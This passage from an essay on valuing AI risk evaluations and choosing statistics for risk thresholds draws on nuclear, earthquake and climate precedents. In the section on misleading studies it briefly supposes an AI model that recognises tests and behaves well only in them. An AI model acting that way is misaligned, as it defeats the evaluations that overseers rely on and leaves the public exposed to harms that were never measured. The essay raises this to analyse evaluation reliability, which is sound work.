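Three protection systems of increasing strength illustrate the measure. They cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. With expected damage added, the totals are €18.3 million, €15.8 million and €17.1 million, so the middle system is best.

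| Uncertain quantity | Value of learning it | Chance of changing the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the cheapest system | €459,000 | 36% |
| Typical size of the load | €336,000 | 37% |
| Strength of the middle system | €81,000 | 7% |
| Cost of exceeding a system's strength | €2,000 | 1% |
| Strength of the most expensive system | 0 | 0% |

The most valuable quantity to learn is the strength of the cheapest system, which the buyer does not currently plan to use. If it proved stronger than expected, the buyer could switch to it and save €2 million. A sensitivity analysis of the damage under the middle system would score this quantity at zero, because the strength of an unbuilt system does not affect that damage. Similarly, an AI company that ranks inputs only by their effect under its current plan could overlook a study of a cheaper safeguard.

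The value of a study also depends on the options available. When Straub and colleagues let the buyer choose any average strength instead of one of three, learning the cost of exceeding it became worth €61,000, up from €2,000, because the buyer could now act on small differences.

Variance shares are a special case of this approach. Straub and colleagues note that an input's first-order Sobol' index equals its share of the EVPI when the decision is to choose a number close to the uncertain result and the loss is proportional to the squared error. A company setting aside a reserve for incident costs might face roughly this problem, but one deciding whether to buy a safeguard does not.

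### Catastrophic risk and AI evaluations

Value-of-information analysis is hard to apply to catastrophes because there is no agreed dollar value for the loss. Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017), on global catastrophic risk (GCR), cites estimates from $10 billion to infinity for the value of preventing a global catastrophe. To avoid choosing one, Barrett measures cost-effectiveness, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe per dollar. The value of research is then the most a funder could spend on it without making research and protection together less cost-effective than protection alone.

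Barrett's example compares a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion food reserve for all of humanity. The asteroid programme is almost certainly more cost-effective if the analysis covers only impacts from space. If the analysis also covers nuclear war, the food reserve has an 80% chance of being more cost-effective, because it would help after either disaster. Perfect information is worth about $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second. He concludes that analysts should consider several catastrophic risks together, because some protections work against more than one.

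The $400 million figure is questionable. Without nuclear war, the food reserve has only a 0.1% chance of being the better option, so research would hardly ever change the choice. Barrett's formula can give a positive value to research that leaves the best option unchanged. By Howard's test such research has no value, because learning how well a chosen protection works does not make it work better. Barrett describes his example as notional and highly idealised, so it is better evidence that the calculation is possible than of how much to spend on research.

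Full calculations of this kind are still rare for AI evaluations. Murray and colleagues' method, for example, produces a distribution of risk. To estimate what an evaluation is worth, an analyst would also need to know which decisions the result could change, such as whether to delay a release, and the cost of each option.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers an evaluation necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. It concludes that no single metric can compare what evaluations reveal, because their informational value has several dimensions, and that analysts still need methods to compare them. Howard's approach gives a single number, but only for one decision-maker with a defined set of options. A test of a model's hacking skills may inform the developer's release decision, a regulator's rules and a bank's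 security budget, and its value differs for each.

The value of an evaluation also depends on who bears the harm. If the company in the illustrative model paid only a tenth of the cost of each incident and the public paid the rest, it would not buy the $4 million safeguard. Perfect knowledge of r would be worth about $0.16 million a year to the company, compared with $2.4 million if it paid the full cost. Developers left to choose their own evaluations will therefore tend to run too few, even if they calculate correctly.

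### Studies that mislead

Accurate information can lead to a worse result in a particular case. In a follow-up paper on the bidding example, Howard calculated that a company that learned its exact cost would end up worse off 7 times in 32, for example by raising its bid and losing a contract it would otherwise have won. Those cases are bad luck, and the information is still worth having on average.

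A study that gives false reassurance can have negative value. Howard noted that a clairvoyant may be imperfect because of chance or because of "incompetence or mendacity" in the source. An AI model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would be such a source. Suppose a test of the company's safeguards always indicates that s is tiny, whatever its true value. A company that believed the result would drop the extra safeguard, and its expected loss would rise from $4.6 million to $6.1 million a year. The test would have a value of −$1.5 million before counting its cost.

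Now suppose the test either reveals s exactly or always gives a reassuring result, and the company does not know which. If the company trusts the result regardless, the test is worth having only if the chance that it always reassures is below about 54%. A company that allows for this possibility can do better by keeping the safeguard when a reassuring result is not convincing. The formulas never give a negative value because they assume that the decision-maker knows how reliable the study is. For AI evaluations, that reliability may be the least certain number in the calculation.

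### Delay and leaks

The formulas also assume that information arrives before the decision and that waiting for it costs nothing. Suppose a study of s takes six months and is accurate to within a factor of 10. Its results are worth about $0.57 million over the remaining six months of the first year. If the company goes without the extra safeguard while it waits, the delay adds $0.76 million to its expected loss, so the study does more harm than good in that year. The company should buy the safeguard now and drop it later if the results allow, provided the contract permits this.

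Results also go out of date. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a Stanford dissertation in decision analysis, examines how the value of information to a decision-maker falls and rises over time. AI evaluations may lose their value quickly. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the "Cooling Tower" attack, but a month later it reported that a newer version could. An evaluation that takes longer than the interval between model versions may describe a system the company has already replaced.

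Some studies also help attackers. A team that measures s by finding ways past the safeguards creates a list of methods that could leak. In the illustrative model, knowing s exactly is worth $1.75 million a year, but that gain would disappear if the study also made attempts about two and a half times as common, even if the company adjusted its choice to the new rate of attempts. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the methods secret and reporting only its estimate of s, but outsiders then have less evidence to check that estimate.

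### When the prior cannot support the sum

All the figures above depend on distributions that someone chose before the study. An analyst who knows only that r is between 0.00005 and 2 can conclude only that the EVPI is between zero and about $3.9 million a year. That range is consistent with funding anything from no research to a large programme, and people with different attitudes to ambiguity would choose differently.

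A distribution that is too narrow is harder to notice. If the company used the narrower interval for s that changed the sensitivity ranking (0.0033 to 0.03), it would no longer buy the safeguard, and the value of learning each input would change.

| Input | Value with the wide interval for s, per year | Value with the narrow interval for s, per year |
|---|---|---|
| s | $1.75 million | $0.3 million |
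| f | $1.1 million | $0.6 million |
| n | $0.9 million | $0.5 million |

If the expert was overconfident, the calculation would make the study that could reveal this look less worthwhile. As with a sensitivity ranking, the analyst can repeat the calculation with other or wider ranges, and treat a study as worthwhile if its value exceeds its cost in most versions.

Analysts also cannot assign probabilities to results they have not imagined. Test attacks designed to measure s might reveal a way of stealing the system that the illustrative model leaves out, or a cheaper safeguard that is not among the company's options. Exploratory studies are more likely to produce such results than repeated measurements of a known parameter, so the formulas probably undervalue exploratory work most.

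## Should a decision rest on the mean, the median or an upper percentile?

Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most 0.02 serious incidents a year, or one in 50 years, from the company in the illustrative model. The estimate of the company's rate r has a median of 0.01, a mean of 0.061 and a 95th percentile of 0.23, and there is about a 36% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit. The median is half the limit, the mean is about three times the limit, and the 95th percentile is more than eleven times. If the regulator doesn't specify which statistic to use, whoever chooses the statistic determines whether the company meets the limit.

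### The mean

The case for the mean comes from expected utility theory, in which a rational person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. It assumes that the company accepts the distribution for r as a fair statement of its beliefs, and that it gives a chance due to ignorance the same weight as an equal chance due to luck, like the bettor who accepts the same odds on a coin before and after it lands. It also assumes that the company's loss is proportional to the number of incidents. At the earlier cost of $100 million per incident, the company then expects to lose $6.1 million a year. The width of the distribution doesn't affect this figure, so the company should be indifferent between this system and one that is certain to have a rate of 0.061.

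The premise about loss is often false, but the argument for the mean doesn't need it. A company that one incident would bankrupt can use the mean chance of at least one incident, which is 4.4% for next year. A regulator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can still use the mean and build that view into the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch nuclear limit that does this. The maximum probability is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with ten deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for one with 100 deaths, so ten times the deaths requires a hundredfold lower probability.

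The mean of a total risk is also the sum of the separate means, whether or not the risks are related. American regulators used to limit the expected casualties from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for the total, which is about the sum of the three. Medians do not add up this way. Suppose ten companies each run a system like the one in the illustrative model, with independent rates, and the regulator allows 0.02 incidents a year from each and 0.2 from all ten. Judged by the median, every company is within its limit. But the median of the total rate is about 0.3, which is over the industry's limit, because at least one of ten draws from a long-tailed distribution is usually high. The mean of the total is 0.61, the sum of the ten companies' means.

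The mean's weakness is that it depends on the part of the distribution analysts know least about. In the illustrative model, rates above one incident a year have a probability of only 0.8% but contribute about 30% of the mean. If a reviewer persuades the analyst to add a 1% chance of a route to harm that would cause ten incidents a year, the mean rises from 0.061 to 0.16. A defender of the mean would say that it should, since a real 1% chance of ten incidents a year is worth worrying about, but evidence seldom distinguishes 1% from 0.1% or 3%, which would give means of 0.07 and 0.36.

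### The median

The median is much steadier than the mean. The reviewer's 1% chance of ten incidents a year would move it only from 0.01 to 0.0102. It is also easy to interpret, because if a company's median is below the limit, its true rate is more likely than not below the limit too.

The median is steady because it doesn't depend on how high the rates above it are. If every rate above the median were a hundred times higher, the mean would be about six incidents a year, but the median would still be 0.01 and the company would still pass.

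The median also depends on which uncertainty the analyst attributes to chance and which to ignorance. This is the National Academies earthquake panel's main objection to using any percentile. Suppose a second analyst uses the same distribution for s, the chance of getting past the safeguards, but thinks s varies at random between attempts because some attackers are more skilled than others. This analyst treats the distribution as a known mixture of attackers, so the average chance per attempt is known to be 2.7%. Only n and f remain uncertain, and the median of r rises to 20 × 0.027 × 0.05, or about 0.027, so the company now fails by the median too. The mean is 0.061 for both analysts.

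### An upper percentile

Under a percentile rule, the company passes only if the analyst is confident enough that the true rate is below the limit. This protects people against an estimate that turns out to be too low. Someone has to choose the percentile, though, and in the illustrative model the company passes at any percentile up to the 64th and fails at any higher one.

Koessler and colleagues describe the need to trade off false negatives, in which a dangerous system passes, against false positives, in which an acceptable one fails, when setting a limit. This trade-off can determine the percentile. If a false negative is k times as bad as a false positive, approval has the lower expected loss when the probability that the rate exceeds the limit is below 1/(1 + k), so each percentile implies a value of k.

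| Percentile that must be below the limit | Value of r in the illustrative model | Implied cost of a false negative, relative to a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 50th (median) | 0.01 | 1 |
| 64th | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| 90th | 0.12 | 9 |
| 95th | 0.23 | 19 |
| 99th | 0.84 | 99 |

The median rule treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which few people would defend for a serious accident. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more serious and less reversible harm, which corresponds to a higher percentile. But the calculation that yields a percentile assumes that all false negatives are equally bad. It gives a true rate of 0.021 the same weight as a true rate of 2, although the second would mean about a hundred times as many incidents. When the harm from a false negative grows with the true rate, the calculation leads back to the mean.

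A percentile also doesn't show how high the rates beyond it are. The average rate within the worst 5% of the distribution is about 0.74, more than three times the 95th percentile, and a fatter tail could raise that average without changing the percentile. Bank regulators had the same problem with trading losses, and the Basel Committee replaced a percentile with the average loss beyond a percentile in its market risk rules, though that average, like the mean, depends on the tail.

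Caution can also compound, as it did when multiplying the upper ends of three ranges gave a rate far above the 95th percentile of r. With ten independent lognormal factors of equal width, the true value has only about a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding the product of their upper ends. A regulator also allows for the same ignorance twice if it sets a low limit because of that ignorance and then compares the limit with a 95th percentile.

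Too much caution can cause harm when the decision is a choice between two risks. Suppose one system is known to cause 0.05 incidents a year, and the estimated rate for another has a median of 0.005 and the same relative spread as the illustrative model. The second system's rate has a 95th percentile of about 0.11 but a mean of 0.031. A regulator who compares the 95th percentiles will choose the first system and should expect about 60% more incidents.

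### How nuclear regulators came to use means

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 reported a median core melt probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound about six times higher. If the distribution was lognormal, the mean was about 1 in 11,000. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. Wider bounds would have left the median unchanged but raised the mean, to about 1 in 3,800 if the upper bound had been 20 times the median.

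The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose mean estimates for its 1986 safety goals. Under these goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and there is a similar goal for deaths from cancer. The Commission chose means because they were customary in cost-benefit analysis and correct for comparing risks of death. The second reason is better, because the risk of dying in a car crash is an average over many people and circumstances and should be compared with an average for the reactor.

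Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, applied mean values to individual decisions about changes to a plant. If a change would raise the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in a million a year, the NRC will normally consider it. For increases between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year, the plant's total frequency should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC normally rules out larger increases. The guide compares mean values with these limits because the limits derive from the safety goals.

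The guide bases the decision on more than the number. The operator must also preserve several independent layers of protection and sufficient safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change. Analysts examine uncertainty about the model's form separately, by varying the assumptions that matter most. These requirements partly make up for what the mean leaves out.

The precedent applies only partly to AI. The mean in the 1975 study was probably about twice the median, while in the illustrative model it is six times the median. Reactor operators also have long failure records that keep their uncertainty ranges narrow, so the choice of statistic matters less for them.

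### The earthquake dispute of 2005

The NRC used medians for earthquakes even after it had adopted means for reactor accidents. Its 1997 guide on choosing the ground motion that a new reactor must withstand relied on a median probability of 1 in 100,000 a year that the motion would be exceeded, and a 2007 guide switched to means.

Each path through an earthquake logic tree gives a hazard curve, which shows the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued in 2005 that the mean of these curves is a poor basis for design when the probabilities are very low. At those probabilities, a few branches with little weight but extreme predictions dominate the mean, which moves to higher percentiles as the shaking gets stronger. Abrahamson and Bommer preferred a percentile chosen for the level of confidence the building's owner wants.

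OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, a set of U.S. earthquake hazard maps, includes a warning that outlier branches can dominate the mean. One map shows the percentile at which the mean falls in each place, and a mean far from the 50th percentile is a sign of this problem.

McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, held that if a decision needs one number, the mean is always preferable to any percentile. They cited modern interpretations of probability, along with the precedents of nuclear safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Musson (2005), in *Against fractiles*, took the same side. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, summarise the position of these writers as the view that the mean hazard simply *is* the hazard, and that to use percentiles is to abandon probability. (PSHA stands for probabilistic seismic hazard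 analysis.)

Marzocchi and colleagues reject this view with an example about biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks one of the boys at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, about 54% of tosses will land heads in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is tossed every time, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. They argue that earthquake hazard resembles the second case, because the same unknown branch of the tree is closest to the truth every year.

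A tester who looks only at the mean of a hazard model can wrongly reject the model. Suppose an analysis lists five possible coins, one of which is the real one, and their mean chance of heads is 54%. A coin with that chance would give between about 44 and 64 heads in 100 tosses 95% of the time, but each of the five coins would usually give a number outside that range. The tester would therefore usually reject the analysis, even though it listed the right coin. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that there is no more reason to use the mean to represent the distribution than the median or the most likely value.

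Their argument is convincing for description and testing but not for a single decision. Someone who must bet on the next toss without knowing which coin is in use should still treat the chance of heads as 54%. Over many tosses of one unknown coin, the whole distribution matters, as it does for ten years of operation in the illustrative model. The decision-maker then needs the expected loss over the whole period, which no single percentile provides.

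The National Academies panel had already identified a better reason to look beyond the mean, in work by the engineer Daniele Veneziano. The decision should depend on the mean alone if the mean will stay the same throughout a project's life. If new evidence might change the mean, the decision should allow for that, because the owner faces an expensive retrofit when the estimate rises above the legal limit after construction but gains little when it falls.

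The same reasoning applies to a released AI system. Suppose the regulator's limit on the mean were 0.07 and the company passed with 0.061. If it then learned s exactly, its new mean would have about a 21% chance of exceeding the limit. If withdrawing a widely used product would cost much more than strengthening its safeguards before release, the company should strengthen them before release. This argument for caution uses only expected cost. It depends on how much of the uncertainty someone may resolve during the system's life, not on the total uncertainty.

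The panel suggested calculating a separate mean for each expert as a rough guide to how the mean might move. In the earlier example, one expert's medians were three times the analyst's central values and the other's were a third of them. If both experts had the same relative ranges as the analyst, their means for r would be about 1.7 and 0.002 incidents a year, so they would disagree about whether the company meets a limit of 0.02 even though they applied the same rule. The panel acknowledged a weakness in this method, since future evidence may prove all the present experts wrong.

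Canada's 2005 building code used median ground motions, and the code has since changed to the mean. Adams (2011), in *Seismic Hazard Maps for the National Building Code of Canada*, listed the choice between median and mean among the less obvious decisions for the next edition. Adams and Halchuk, in *Uncertainty spread in the 5th Generation seismic hazard results used in NBCC2015*, report that the 2015 code uses the mean alone, and warn that uncertainty around the mean affects how reliable the resulting designs are. The 2020 code also uses means, according to Kolaj, Halchuk and Adams in *Sixth-generation seismic hazard model of Canada*.

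### When no single distribution is credible

All three statistics require a single probability distribution. An analyst who has only bounds, or several rival models and no defensible way to weight them, faces uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, which economists call **ambiguity**.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat ambiguity differently from ordinary chance. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. When the prize is the same, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability for black fits both choices. The first implies that it is below 1/3, the probability of red, and the second implies that it is above 1/3, since yellow is part of both bets.

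Defenders of expected utility consider the preference for known odds a mistake that people should correct once someone explains it, while others consider it reasonable. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed the second view into a rule called **maxmin expected utility**. The decision-maker holds a set of distributions, calculates the expected result of each action under every one, and chooses the action whose worst expected result is best. For the urn, the chance of drawing black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on black has no chance of winning, compared with 1/3 for red, and a bet on "red or yellow" has a 1/3 chance, compared with a certain 2/3 for "black or yellow". The rule therefore chooses red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second, as most people do.

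The statistician Leonard Savage proposed **minimax regret** in 1951. It compares each action with the best one available in the same circumstances. The difference in cost is the regret, and the decision-maker chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. The two rules can lead to different choices. In the earlier logic tree, misuse attempts are either independent or ten times more common because someone has published a way around the safeguards. Suppose the company can prevent 90% of incidents for $50 million a year and gives the branches no weights.

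| Expected yearly cost | Independent attempts | Published method | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safeguard | $6 million | $61 million | $61 million | $5 million |
| Extra safeguard | $51 million | $56 million | $56 million | $45 million |

A company using maxmin would choose the safeguard, even though it costs $45 million more than going without in one case and saves only $5 million in the other. A company minimizing its maximum regret would go without it, as would one minimizing expected cost, unless it gives the published method a probability of at least 90%.

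The table shows why critics say that worst-case rules ignore evidence. Maxmin gives the same answer whether the published method has a probability of 30% or one in a thousand. Anyone who wants a cautious decision can get one by adding an alarming distribution to the set, and showing that it is improbable doesn't change the decision unless the distribution is removed.

Maxmin can also make people avoid free information. Suppose someone wins a prize if a fair coin lands heads. Before they see the result, a stranger tosses a second coin of completely unknown bias and tells them only whether the two coins match. If the coins match, the chance that the fair coin landed heads equals the unknown chance that the second coin lands heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A maxmin decision-maker now values the bet at its worst case, which is nothing, so they would have paid not to be told.

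Minimax regret has a different flaw. Adding an option nobody would choose can change the recommendation. Suppose an insurer offers the company a policy that costs $94 million a year and pays out $150 million if someone publishes a method. With the policy, the company's cost would be $100 million with independent attempts and $5 million with a published method. The policy has by far the largest maximum regret, $94 million, so the rule rejects it. But its low cost in the second case raises the maximum regret to $56 million without a safeguard and $51 million with one, so the rule now recommends the safeguard.

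Defenders of maxmin reply that the set should contain only distributions the decision-maker takes seriously, so evidence affects the decision by shrinking the set. Negotiating the set's size in advance, as Chowdhary and Dupuis propose, would make the set harder to manipulate. The reply is fair, but choosing where the set ends is then as arbitrary as choosing between a 95th and a 99th percentile.

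Canada's 2005 earthquake maps applied a worst-case rule across models. The Geological Survey of Canada had two models of where earthquakes would occur, one based on historical clusters and the other spreading the activity along large geological structures. At each location the Survey used whichever model gave the stronger shaking, a method Adams describes as "robust". The Survey had no reason to prefer either model, and it thought that averaging them would weaken protection where earthquakes had been common without adding enough where large ones might come. It later dropped the method, largely because people had begun to use the maps for other purposes, such as estimating losses. Taking the maximum could also understate the hazard where the maps joined areas affected by separate earthquake sources. The hazard there came from both sources, and the correct total was about 40% higher than the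 larger of the two.

**Robust decision making**, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, has no formula for the final choice. Analysts propose a strategy, test it under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then revise the strategy or add an alternative, and show the decision-maker the trade-offs. In the illustrative model, going without the $4 million safeguard does badly whenever n × s × f is above 0.044. With 20 attempts a year and a 5% chance of serious harm, that requires s to be above 4.4%. With 80 attempts and a 25% chance, s only needs to be above 0.22%. The company could release the system without the safeguard, monitor attempts, and commit to buying the safeguard once its estimate of n × s × f passes 0.044. Somebody still has to judge how plausible it is that the true value is above that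 threshold, so the decision still depends on probabilities, but only for that question.

### Which statistic should an AI threshold use?

Several proposals for AI implicitly use the mean without discussing the alternatives. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define tiers by expected harm and attach required safety measures to each in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of specialists at Oxford. They recommend tiers based on scenarios instead when estimates have unacceptably large error bars.

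The choice of statistic could change the decision. The memo suggests, as an example, that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. In the illustrative model, the chance of at least one serious incident next year is 1.0% at the median, 4.4% on average and 20% at the 95th percentile. The system is therefore at the acceptable level if judged by the median, close to the unacceptable level by the mean and far above it by the 95th percentile.

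Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule. They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, mainly by helping companies set the capability levels at which a model needs extra safety measures. Crossing a risk threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more evaluations. Using thresholds this way reduces the damage from a poor choice of statistic, since no single number blocks a release. It also lets a company disregard an unwelcome estimate, whichever statistic it uses.

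Governments have not settled the question. The final version of the EU's Code of Practice (2025) calls for a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty but largely lets providers choose its size. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists setting risk criteria and deciding whether a risk is acceptable among the areas with unresolved problems.

The mean is the best default for an AI threshold. Means can be added across companies to give the total risk, and they stay the same however analysts divide uncertainty between chance and lack of knowledge, a division they disagree about. The mean also gives some of the protection of a percentile. Because rates cannot be negative, a company with a mean of 0.02 or less has at most a 10% chance of a true rate above 0.2. A median of 0.02 guarantees only that this chance is at most 50%.

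A limit on the mean should come with a check on the tail. If a small part of the distribution accounts for most of the mean, as in the illustrative model, the analyst should say what evidence supports that part and how the mean changes under other defensible assumptions. For irreversible harm, the regulator could add a second condition, such as at most a 5% chance that the true rate is more than ten times the limit. The illustrative company would narrowly fail this condition, with a chance of about 5.8%. When nobody can defend a distribution, a regulator that quotes a mean is relying on the analyst's choice of shape. The robust methods at least show which assumptions would reverse the decision.

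The choice of statistic also affects what companies gain by misstating their uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds reward artificially low estimates. Under a limit on the mean or an upper percentile, a company can lower its result by claiming to know more than it does, without changing its central estimate. The company in the illustrative model could keep its median of 0.01 and bring its mean down to 0.02 by reporting a 95th percentile seven times the median instead of 23 times. If it reported its uncertainty honestly, its mean would be too high for release. A limit on the median removes this incentive, but only because the median ignores the range. A regulator that adopts the mean therefore has to examine the width of each input range as closely as its centre, for instance by using outside assessors and scoring their past ranges against what happened.

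## How should a wide range be reported to decision-makers?

A regulator or a company's board rarely needs everything an analyst has calculated. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels at which analysts treat uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5. The higher levels give the reader more information but take more work. The table applies the levels, as Touzet and colleagues summarise them, to the illustrative model.

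| Level | What the analyst reports | Illustrative model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | People may misuse the system to cause serious harm |
| 1 | The worst case | 80 serious incidents a year, if people make 80 attempts and all of them cause serious harm |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 2 a year, with every input at the top of its 90% interval |
| 3 | A best estimate | 0.01 a year (median) or 0.061 (mean) |
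| 4 | One risk curve, combining chance and ignorance | Next year, a 4.4% chance of at least one incident and a 0.8% chance of two or more |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | The chance of at least one incident next year is 1.0% on the median curve, with a 90% interval from 0.04% to 20% |

Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels when decisions about AI carry high stakes. The right level also depends on the options. If the extra safeguard costs $0.1 million a year, it pays for itself at any rate above about 0.001 incidents a year. Both best estimates at level 3, the median and the mean, are well above that, so the company can buy the safeguard without seeing a curve. If the safeguard costs $4 million a year, the break-even rate is 0.044, which lies between the median and the mean, so an analyst who reports only one of them has in effect made the decision. If one incident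 would bankrupt the company, it needs the probability of at least one incident, which is reported at level 4. For a ten-year commitment it needs level 5, because compounding the single curve from level 4 gives a 36% chance of an incident, while the family of curves at level 5 gives 22%.

The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) takes a similar view of environmental rules. It accepts standard default assumptions when a fuller analysis of uncertainty is unlikely to affect the decision. When the analysis does matter, the report favours showing the whole distribution, because officials then have to choose a tolerable level of risk openly and can explain their choice.

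### Recording what the number depends on

A range is hard to use without a record of the assumptions behind it. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, describe how American reactor operators should keep such a record for the NRC. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment.)

The operator first works out which risk results the decision requires. It then checks whether the risk model covers everything relevant and whether any omission could matter. After calculating the parameter uncertainty, it examines doubts about the model's form. For each doubt, it records which part of the risk model is affected, which approach or assumption the analysts chose, and whether that choice makes the estimate too cautious. It then identifies the "key" doubts, those that matter for the comparison with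 the NRC's limits. If its case is still weak, the operator can narrow its request, refine the analysis, or offer compensating measures and monitoring. NRC staff review parameter, model and completeness uncertainty separately.

The illustrative model would fail this screening because it leaves out theft of the system. In the earlier example, theft added about 0.02 incidents a year, which equals the regulator's entire limit, so the company could not treat it as minor.

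The record has to reach decision-makers. Two reviews after Hurricane Katrina found that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences, needed to be more explicit about uncertainty. In a preface to the Corps' *Principles of Risk Analysis for Water Resources* (2017), its chief economist, David Moser, wrote that analysts must report a range of values, with likelihoods when possible. Every decision document must also state how uncertainty affects the results and how much confidence analysts have in them.

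### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gives its authors two sets of terms, one of them for stating how probable an outcome is.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
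| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale expresses confidence in a finding, in five steps from very low to very high. Authors judge confidence, rather than calculate it, from the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and from how far the experts agree. The IPCC's 2010 guidance calls for high or very high confidence behind any likelihood term, so authors should not attach one to a probability based on thin evidence. Belief and Plausibility also separate what the evidence supports from what is unknown, but with numbers.

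The likelihood scale is too coarse at the low end for catastrophes. The illustrative model's 4.4% chance of an incident next year and a one-in-a-million chance both count as "very unlikely". An AI risk analyst using the scale would need to add several terms below 1%, each covering perhaps a factor of ten.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested members of the public in 24 countries and found that they read the IPCC's verbal probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so "very unlikely" sounded more probable than it should. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

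### How readers respond to a range

Officials sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including a replication with a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on topics such as migration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, some saw the figure with a numerical range, and some saw it with a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

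People who were shown the uncertainty noticed it and considered the figures less certain. Their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. These results support reporting a numerical range, such as "between 0.0004 and 0.23", rather than saying "there is some uncertainty around this estimate", which doesn't show how large the uncertainty is.

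The evidence is weaker for AI risk than for official statistics. The experiments used measured facts with fairly narrow ranges, whereas the top of the illustrative model's interval is more than 500 times the bottom. In older American research on environmental hazards, readers took an agency's discussion of uncertainty as a sign of both honesty and incompetence, and other features of the stories they read affected their views of the hazard far more.

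A board member may trust the analyst completely and still assume that all values in the range are equally likely. The analyst can prevent this by giving the median with the interval, and should also state what quantity the range describes so that nobody reads a range for the rate as a forecast.

### What AI companies report now

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed official request for AI risk estimates. Companies that sign it commit to estimating every systemic risk they identify. CSET describes this as assessing each risk's probability and severity. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies can give the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format, using words or numbers. The Code's examples range from a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", to a matrix with a percentage range for probability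 and a range in euros for damage.

The Code allows both a one-word score and a distribution, though they are at opposite ends of Paté-Cornell's scale. It is more specific about uncertainty over timing, requiring signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give time ranges or probability distributions, and must justify them with the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. The Code also calls for more detailed documentation of larger risks, which would support asking for a full distribution for the largest ones.

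Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies have no specific guidance on how to make estimates easy to interpret while staying faithful to the uncertainty, and they list this as an open problem. One difficulty is that a single risk may involve several interacting scenarios, which a single score would hide. Jackson and colleagues add that without standard methods, regulators are left with qualitative descriptions. California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit recommend risk assessments without defining the method.

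In 2026, in the system cards it publishes with new models, Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and misalignment risk "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither rating is a probability or a range, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk doubled, rose a hundredfold or stayed the same while the assessors changed their standard. If "very low" meant what "very unlikely" means to the IPCC, it could cover a 9% chance, which few people would call very low for a serious accident.

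Companies could keep verbal risk ratings but define them. In the UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues cite, officials place threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of impact and likelihood categories. If a company published the probability band, time period and harm behind each rating, readers could compare ratings even if a band spanned two orders of magnitude. Jackson and colleagues also favour tiered disclosure, which would let a company give regulators details that could help attackers if published.

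### Are such numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that precise-looking figures for the risk of AI catastrophe do more harm than good in policy, because governments must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them, and an unexplained number does not provide that justification. They do not object to forecasting as research or to its use by companies.

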